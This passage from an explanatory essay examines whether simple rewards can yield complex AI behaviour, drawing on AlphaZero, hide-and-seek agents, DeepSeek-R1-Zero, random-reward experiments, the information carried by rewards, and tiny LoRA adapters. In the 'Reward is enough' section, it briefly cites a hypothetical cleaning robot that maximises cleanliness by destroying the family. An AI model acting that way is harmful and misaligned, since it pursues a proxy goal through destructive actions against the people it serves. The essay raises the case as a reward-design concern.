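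They also checked whether such jagged policies arise without careful design. In 1,000 randomly generated worlds, the transitions for each action had at most four straight pieces, the reward was s, and each run lasted 10 steps. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of these worlds. When they generated transitions with more ups and downs, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of cases.

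In one of these worlds, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal Q-function about 40,000. Dong and colleagues trained a network with 16,384 hidden neurons to estimate Q over a million runs, and it never came close to the optimal reward. When they added a planner that used a learned model to look three steps ahead, the agent became nearly optimal. The planner makes up for a cruder Q-function by doing more calculation before each action. Each extra step of lookahead can halve the number of pieces the Q-function needs, but it also doubles the running time of a planner that tries every sequence of actions.

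It isn't clear that the network failed because the policy was too complex. A single hidden layer of under 1,000 neurons can represent 765 pieces, so the main obstacles were probably the more complicated Q-function and the training. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks on which even large networks would fail. They found none among the tasks they tried, which included simulated walking and turning a cube in a robot hand.

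*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) shows, by contrast, that for a class of decision processes, networks can approximate the Q-function without their size growing exponentially with the number of state dimensions. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues study a one-dimensional state, where the exponential growth comes from looking further ahead.

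### Charging for computation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a measure of complexity that includes both length and computation. She represents a policy as a program that writes out a circuit, which then chooses the actions. The policy's complexity C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which stands for the time needed per decision
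- the memory that the circuit needs
- the logarithm of the time that the program takes to write the circuit, which corresponds to training time
- the memory that the program uses while doing so

The logarithms put searching and storing on the same scale. Kosoy allows some weights to be zero. If the weight on memory is zero and the other weights are 1, searching the lock's 2^100 settings adds about 100 to a policy's complexity, and so does storing a 100-bit answer. By this measure, a short program that searches every line of play is no longer a simple policy.

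Kosoy uses C to define how goal-directed a policy is. Choose a goal and an assumption about the world, and find the cheapest policy that serves this goal at least as well as the given one. Then compute

g = C(cheapest such policy) − C(goal) − (complexity of the assumed world)

where the last term measures how far the assumption departs from a default that favours simple worlds. The policy's goal-directedness is the highest g that any choice of goal and world can achieve. A large g means that the policy takes much more length or computation than the goal and the world together.

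The subtraction rules out some empty explanations. Any policy is optimal for the goal "do exactly what this policy does", but that goal is as complex as the policy, so g is about 0. It is also about 0 if we assume a world that punishes every deviation from the policy, because the world then contains the whole policy. An ordinary goal also gives a low g if planning is easy. With the same weights, a standard planning method for the 1,000-room building might finish in a billion steps, which adds only about 30. For the 3-SAT process, g could grow without limit. If the hardest formulas take exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, solving them adds an amount proportional to n, while checking an answer adds an amount that grows only like log n.

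The definition is useful only if step 3 fails for C, because otherwise no policy could have a large g. But the definition doesn't show that trained agents have a large g. The value of g depends on the five weights, and nobody has a practical way to find the equally good policy with the lowest C for a real agent. An agent that acts perfectly in an easy world also gets a low g, however much it seems to care about its goal.

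### What AlphaZero's weights contain

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, is a real example of a large network with a short description, which consists of the games' rules and the training code. Yet its tens of millions of parameters seem to contain a great deal that the rules and code do not. Someone who has the network can choose a strong move at once, without first running the thousands of chip-hours of training that they would need if they had only the rules and code.

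Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this puzzle with a measure of information that depends on the observer's computing time. Suppose we want to send someone a body of data X as briefly as possible. We can first send a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the details that P fails to predict. Among the programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the expected total length smallest:

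|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can use. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A million zeros have almost no epiplexity and almost no entropy. A million coin tosses have low epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, because the best program gives heads a 50% chance on every toss. The same is true of a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator, even if a short program and a 256-bit seed produced them, because an observer with limited time can't find the pattern.

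Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict the row 48 steps later, and estimated epiplexity from how the networks' predictions improved during training. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress and the result looked random. Under rule 54, they kept improving and picked up far more structure. Each of these rules takes eight bits to specify, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a network can learn from its results.

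With enough computing power, networks could solve rule 54 differently, by working through intermediate rows and applying the rule over and over. This method takes only a short program, so the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Networks with less computing power had to learn about the larger patterns that move and collide along the row.

Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. An observer with unlimited time could play perfect chess using a short program that searches every line, without knowing anything about openings or the relative values of pieces. An observer with only seconds per move needs that knowledge, which AlphaZero's training produces through computation. If the time limit were long enough to repeat the training, the observer would need only the short training program.

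This explanation is still informal because Finzi and colleagues didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. Their proof that data with high epiplexity exist is also weak. It assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and guarantees only that epiplexity can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. For a trillion bits, that is about 40 bits, up to a constant factor.

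Epiplexity also doesn't separate the reward's contribution from those of the rules and the training method. Suppose we reverse AlphaZero's reward, so that each player tries to get checkmated. The new reward function is as short as the old one, and the resulting games might contain just as much structure, but much of what the network learned would be useless or harmful in ordinary chess. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, regardless of its use, so two rewards could get the same score even if the agent learned what the designer wanted from only one of them.

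## What have agents learned from simple rewards?

The case against step 3 has so far rested mainly on proofs and on environments designed to illustrate a point. An optimal policy may be long or hard to compute, but an agent might never learn anything close to it. Since 2017, however, several experiments have produced complicated behaviour from rewards that can be written in a line or two. The complexity always came from something other than the reward, but its source varied between experiments.

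### Chess from wins, draws and losses

AlphaZero earned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights, but no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Training repeats three steps:

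1. Before each move, a search guided by the network tries out many continuations and turns its findings into new move probabilities.
2. The program plays both sides according to these probabilities until the game ends and the rules determine the result.
3. An update shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those from the search.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and as the network improves, so does the search. This gives the network much more detailed feedback than one result per game, but the computer works out all of it from the rules and the reward.

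AlphaZero trained for 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, while 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It had also discovered the 12 most common human openings.

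The board is small and AlphaZero's only opponent was itself, so the complexity of what it learned came from computing what the rules imply. Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the designers supplied much more than the reward, including the rules, the tree search and a format that allows only legal moves. This is true, so the reward alone cannot explain what AlphaZero learned. But the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, also learned shogi and Go, so these contributions cannot have contained much knowledge specific to chess. In Stockfish, by contrast, people chose which features of a position matter, such as king safety and pawn structure.

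### The same reward on different ground

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies to move along obstacle courses. The reward for the four-legged body was

r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

where v is its forward speed, n measures how upright its torso is (from 1 down to −1 when it is upside down), and u lists the forces at its joints. The rewards for a two-legged walker and a humanoid had five terms each, so "simple" here means a short formula and not a single number for success.

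A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls or rough ground. The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others. None of the rewards was specifically for jumping, crouching or turning. Heess and colleagues don't report the total amount of training on these courses, but in their tests on flat ground, each update for the walker used up to 64,000 time steps.

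The terrain is the obvious source of these skills, much as the beach explains the winding path of Simon's ant. An agent rewarded for forward speed has no reason to jump on flat ground. Heess and colleagues compared agents trained on flat ground with agents trained on hurdles. The agents trained on hurdles coped better with some changes that neither group had met in training, such as different friction, slopes or weaker joints. They had therefore learned something more general than how to clear a hurdle.

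The humanoid was less reliable. Its gait varied between training runs and often looked odd, and small changes to the reward or to the rule for ending an episode affected the result. Rewarding forward speed doesn't determine the style of walking, so a designer who cares about style has to specify it.

### Opponents that keep changing the task

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) argues that opponents can replace terrain, which takes work to build. It claims that competition can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". The agents had human-like or ant-like bodies and played four games in nearly empty arenas. In sumo, the winner got +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both got −1,000 for a draw. The other games were a race to opposite goals, a game in which one agent blocks the other's path, and a penalty shoot-out.

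The agents learned to tackle, duck, block with their arms and kick a ball high. One sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Early in training, the agents also got a reward at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. This reward shrank to zero over the first 500 updates, or 1,000 in the shoot-out. That phase was 10–15% of training, and each update used about 410,000 time steps, so a typical run lasted very roughly 1.4 to 2 billion steps.

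Agents that kept the extra reward throughout lost to the others by a clear margin. In sumo, they only stood and moved towards the centre. In the shoot-out, the kicker carried the ball towards the goal, and a well-trained defender easily stopped it. Here the more detailed reward led to cruder behaviour, the opposite of what step 4 predicts.

Whether behaviour can be more complex than its environment depends on what "complex" means. If it means description length, opponents don't raise the earlier bound on trained policies, because rerunning the training recreates the opponents too. But behaviour can plausibly be more complex than its environment to an observer with limited time, who could not work out how to fake a sidestep from the rules of sumo alone. As in chess, the complexity comes from computation, which here takes the form of opponents.

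The most elaborate case is a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. During the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything for hiding or seeking. Six strategies appeared in turn:

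1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. Some 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Another 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a loose box and rode the box to the shelter.
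6. Hiders locked every box before they built anything.

The reward stayed the same throughout, but each side's progress changed what the other side had to do to earn it. This sequence also depended on the environment. Seekers could ride boxes only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were gripping. Fewer strategies appeared when the rooms and starting positions varied less. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages in this world, because its boxes and ramps allow only so many strategies. *Neural MMO*, a 2019 paper on a simulated world with many competing agents, similarly describes competition as a magnifier of the challenges that an environment already offers.

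The skills also gave agents little advantage on new tasks. On three of five new tasks with the same boxes and ramps, agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents trained to seek novelty.

### Language models and checkable answers

All of these agents started from random weights, whereas language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge. The most successful simple rewards for language models are verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the right format, and it did not score the reasoning.

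For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with one another. If r is a response's reward, the update is proportional to

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four are correct. The four correct responses get an advantage of A ≈ 1.73 and the others get A ≈ −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write responses like the correct ones.

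The model wrote about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary school students in the US, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, though the reward included no term for either. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single solution. DeepSeek discouraged this in the later R1 model by adding a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

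The rule "1 if the answer is correct" is longer than it looks, because the computer needs a reference answer or a set of tests for each question. Going by the training figures, there were about 208,000 different questions. Even so, the answers take up far less space than the model's weights.

Formal mathematics needs no answer key, because a small program can check any proof written in the programming language Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model first translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on a set of 80 million. For a hard new problem, it trained again on many variants of just that problem. It solved three problems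 from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six, which Nature Asia (2025) reports as equal to a silver medal.

Later systems went further with the same checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for university students, and two that produced formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such systems combine trained models with search, software tools and informal reasoning, so we can't tell from these results how much the reward contributed.

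### What the pretrained model could already do

If the base model could already solve the problems, the trained model has learned less from the reward than one might infer from its scores. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

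The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' gains. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

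A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

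*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why models lose solutions to problems like B. A correct solution that appears 1% of the time is absent from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, so training can rarely reinforce it. Meanwhile, training on other problems shifts the model towards what works on them. The rare solutions survived when training kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems at risk of this loss. The reward was the same with and without this constraint, so its simplicity did not cause the loss.

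Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve, at least as people practised it in early 2025. They suggest that longer training and better exploration might overcome this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order can already take a model beyond it.

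The dispute is partly about what it means to say that a model could "already" solve a problem. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, AlphaZero's untrained network could have played a perfect game by luck. If a game takes 40 moves and only one of 30 legal moves is right each time, that would happen about once in 10^59 games, so it would be odd to say that the network could already play chess. The base language models, however, often needed no more than about 1,000 attempts, so it is fair to say that most of the ability was there before reinforcement learning. Language models are therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a simple reward can build complex behaviour from little prior ability.

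### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the best-known case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, was trained on random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so fewer than 8 of those points depended on the reward being correct. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

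Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, so at first it seems that they should have no systematic effect. The review sets out three competing explanations:

- The training method may add a bias. It limits how much an update can change each word's probability in relative terms, for example by 20%. A word with a probability of 1% then stops gaining at 1.2%, whereas a word at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Random updates could therefore strengthen existing habits, and Qwen has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
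- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may simply benefit more. Supporters of this view calculate that the bias in the first explanation is too small to matter, and they report gains in models other than Qwen.

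*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of an OLMo-2 model, from before and after a further stage of training on text, trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. Only one improved, so the difference must come from the models and not from which responses happened to earn a reward.

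A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any real skill that appears under it must come from the model. Without a random reward for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score is due to the reward. For example, AIME 2024 is older than DeepSeek's base model, so leaked questions might explain part of R1-Zero's improvement.

### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. It adds that this may hold for many simple rewards in many environments.

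One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To keep a kitchen clean, it would need perception to recognise dirty dishes, motor control to handle them without breaking them, memory to know where they go, and perhaps social skills to persuade children to make less mess. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recounts another example, in which an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. The agent might learn to make tools, study how pebbles form and persuade people to help it.

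The pebble reward is simpler than the robot's. A short program with a camera could probably count round pebbles. The robot's reward comes from a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen, according to a footnote to the example, so a full description of that reward would have to include the person's judgement.

Roitblat's main objection in TechTalks is that the thesis is circular and too vague to test. The thesis defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. The objection holds against the weaker half of the thesis, which is that we can understand some behaviour as maximising a reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so this claim rules out no behaviour.

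The stronger half of the thesis, about simple rewards in rich environments, rules some things out, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with it. Agents learned to jump when there were gaps, and to use ramps when there were shelters to enter. But the thesis doesn't specify how rich an environment must be or how much training an agent needs, so if an agent fails to become intelligent, a supporter can always blame the environment. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, states that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough. In a proper test, researchers would fix the reward, the environment and the amount of training, and predict which abilities will appear. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last stage of hide-and-seek, but two more stages followed.

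Roitblat also argues that rewards can only select among behaviours that already exist. That is true of a single round of selection, but over many rounds, each update changes what the agent is likely to try next. Seekers that had never learned to use ramps would rarely have got on top of a box, so the fifth strategy was realistic only after the third.

Other critics worry about what such agents would do. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the family. This is a serious problem for whoever writes the reward, but it does not support step 3, because carrying out such a plan would require very complex behaviour.

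### Rewards that the agent never finds

Agents have also failed to learn from simple rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a skull before earning any points, and early deep reinforcement learning agents scored almost nothing. An agent that starts with random actions hardly ever gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

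A simple reward can be hard to learn from even when the best policy is trivial. Suppose 20 rooms stand in a row, each with four doors. Door 1 always leads to the next room, and any other door ends the attempt. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving the last room and nothing before that. The optimal policy is "always take door 1", but an agent that picks doors at random succeeds only about once in a trillion (4^20) attempts.

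Now let the agent begin in the last room, where it needs about four attempts to find the right door. Once it has learned this, it begins one room earlier, and so on back to the first. The whole policy then takes about 80 attempts. The reward and the optimal policy are exactly the same as before, and only the starting point has changed. **The exploration problem therefore limits which policies an agent can find, and not which policies a reward can ask for.**

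The experiments got around the problem in different ways. Bansal and colleagues found the early reward for standing and moving essential, because a humanoid that can't walk almost never wins by chance. Heess and colleagues' walker improved faster when the hurdles grew gradually taller along the course, and they note that a walker would learn little from very tall hurdles alone. AlphaZero needed no such help at the start, because two players who move at random still finish their games, and sometimes one of them wins. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable later on, because the opponent is about as strong as the learner.

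Language models can produce some correct answers at the start of reinforcement learning mostly because of pretraining. R1-Zero's base model already answered 15.6% of the AIME questions correctly, so many groups of responses included a correct one to reinforce. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong and have the same format, every reward equals the mean, and the update is zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of training on verifiable rewards, because a model learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. A network with random weights would have this problem on every question. If it chose from 100,000 possible tokens, it would produce a particular two-token answer only once in 10 billion attempts on average.

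## How much information does the reward signal carry into the policy?

A group of 16 wrong answers produces no update because every response earned the same reward. More generally, a learner gains information from a reward only if it could not have predicted that reward. Information theory measures this unpredictability in bits. We can therefore quantify the third version of step 3, in which a learner cannot gain more complexity than the reward signal has delivered.

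### Bits per attempt

An event with probability q conveys −log₂ q bits when it happens, so rare events convey more than common ones. If an agent passes a test with probability p, a pass conveys −log₂ p bits and a failure conveys −log₂(1 − p). The average over both is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Showing the agent the correct answer instead conveys −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the agent had given that answer.

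| Pass rate p | Pass-or-fail reward, H(p) | Correct answer, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |

If an attempt passes with probability p = 0.001, a pass conveys about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014 bits. The average attempt therefore conveys about 0.011 bits, so seeing the answer once provides as much information as nearly 900 attempts.

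H(p) is only an upper bound on the information the reward conveys. If a coin toss decides the reward, p = 0.5 and H(p) = 1 bit, but the reward conveys nothing about the task. The random rewards used to train the Qwen models were like this. The last row of the table needs the same caution, because a pass-or-fail reward cannot convey more than the correct answer does. Part of the unpredictability in that row comes from the agent's random choice of answer, which the agent already knows.

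*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small experiment in which simple networks had to memorise one number out of N. Networks that were shown the number needed two episodes whether N was 10, 100 or 500. Networks that were instead rewarded for an exact match needed about 19, 129 and 599 episodes. The low chance of guessing correctly explains this increase better than the one-bit limit does. A reply of "higher" or "lower" also conveys about one bit, but a player who uses it to halve the range each time can find one number in 100 within seven guesses.

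### The argument that reinforcement learning is short of information

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this accounting to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A token can convey about 16 bits at the start of pretraining, but only about 3 once the model can predict most of the text. Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. If each parameter takes up about 30 bits, the model has about 3 bits of storage per token.

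Ord bases his estimate for reinforcement learning on the length of an attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one, so the reward provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half might use a million tokens. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

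The shortage is worst for an agent that starts with no skill. Suppose its initial pass rate is 0.00001, and each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. The agent needs four such improvements to reach a pass rate of 0.1, where the reward still conveys less than half a bit per attempt.

Ord accepted that reinforcement learning had clearly improved models at mathematics and programming, but he guessed that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of what they learn more than the depth. His example was a DeepMind agent that was superhuman at Go but could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. He therefore expected models to show fewer abilities that nobody had trained them for. That expectation does not follow from the calculation alone, because a few bits could teach a habit useful in many fields, such as checking one's work.

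Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* adds evidence from the benchmark scores of OpenAI's reasoning models. A gain in score that takes 100 times more computation when answering typically takes 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. A shortage of information in the reward might help explain why reinforcement learning needs so much more, but computation is an indirect measure of bits because, for instance, longer attempts use more computation for each reward.

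### Keeping the pass rate near one half

The ceiling is highest when the agent passes about half the time, so designers can get more information from the same reward by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. In the row of 20 rooms from the previous section, an agent that starts in the first room and picks doors at random gets about 4 × 10^−11 bits per attempt, although the whole policy takes only 40 bits to specify. If the agent starts in the last room, its pass rate is 1/4 and each attempt conveys up to 0.81 bits. If designers then move the start back one room each time the agent learns the current one, its pass rate begins at 1/4 in every new room. Researchers call this sequence of increasingly difficult tasks a curriculum.

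Self-play produces a curriculum automatically, because wins and losses stay about equally likely as both players improve. A beginner who plays only against a chess champion will lose every game and learn nothing from the results. An AlphaZero game can end in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result could carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Pretraining does much to make rewards informative for language models, because it lets them answer some questions correctly before reinforcement learning begins. R1-Zero's base model started with a 15.6% pass rate on AIME, at which each reward for correctness could convey up to about 0.6 bits on average. The true figure was probably lower, because the pass rate is an average that includes questions the model almost always got wrong.

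The same problem returns when the agent passes almost every attempt. At a pass rate of 99%, an attempt conveys at most 0.08 bits, so the agent needs many attempts to learn how to avoid the remaining failures.

### Training a few thousand numbers, or 13

If the reward conveys few bits, a model should need few trainable numbers to store what it learns from them. Researchers can test this with adapters, which are small sets of trainable numbers added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

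W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 has only 8,192.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. With a suitable learning rate for each adapter size, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. Adapters of different sizes also did equally well with a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems, where the responses grew longer and the model learned to check its work.

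The researchers had predicted this result by counting bits. A training run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would provide at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. In supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce example texts, small adapters fell behind once the dataset became too large for them.

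Thinking Machines Lab also derives the limit from the form of the update. A basic policy-gradient update is

G = S · Adv

where S is the change to the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and Adv (the advantage) is a number computed from the reward. Given the current model and the training history, the attempt itself contains no new information about the reward function R. Everything the update reveals about R must therefore come through Adv:

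I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the information that G provides about R. If Adv can take B different values, that information is at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went much smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced an adapter called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

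U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the existing matrix W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

With 13 such numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised training with adapters of the same sizes reached 83% and 84%. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%.

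The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the description length K(trained model | base model) is at most 208 bits plus a constant for the fixed parts of the adapter. The small adapter worked because the model needed only a small change, not because the reward carried little information. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, which gave 90,000 rewards and up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the 13 numbers can hold.

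The size of the change needed depends on the base model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. *Tina* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA could compete with other reasoning models built from the same base.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, but Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. They trained a larger adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the result and rounded its numbers to save space. The final adapters were 14,796 times more compressible on average and kept 84–97% of the performance.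 In mathematics, this method achieved about 10% more reward than training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning, so direct training can miss better solutions that would fit in the tiny adapter.

They used the small size to prove that the models had learned something general. If an update takes C bits and training used m problems, then with probability 1 − δ, and many attempts per problem, the average score on new problems is lower than on the training problems by at most about

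√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. An update this small cannot store 7,500 answers, so most of the improvement must come from something that also works on other problems. For an adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the formula gives far more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

Two other studies suggest that the number of bits does not predict which adapter will work. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, trained a small Qwen model with one reward per response, one per reasoning step, or one per token. In 54 runs, rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning under all three rewards, although the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters if the number of bits determined the necessary size. With one reward per response, for example,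 rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%.

This test may have been too short to use the full capacity of even the smallest adapter. A rank-1 adapter for this model might store a few million bits. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so the densest reward scored fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and many of those scores were probably redundant.

Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that adding capacity can even reduce accuracy. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a rank-64 LoRA adapter scored 73.1% and a rank-128 adapter scored 4.7%. Adapters that spread their changes over more directions remained stable. The success of very small adapters fits the claim that rewards provide few bits of information, but it also depends on the base model and on how the adapter can change the weights.

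### Why a few bits can be enough

One reply to Ord's argument is that a reward carries few bits, but they all concern the task. Ord accepts that this weakens his comparison, since the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of very little use to a model, while success or failure is almost always relevant.

Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why supervised training needs larger adapters. At roughly one bit per token, a 300-token solution contains about 300 bits, but many of them concern wording, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". Nothing in the example separates these details from the step that makes the solution correct, so the model has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions, and a given wording appears about as often in successful solutions as in failed ones. Over many attempts, the effects of wording cancel out, while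 the effects of features that lead to success add up.

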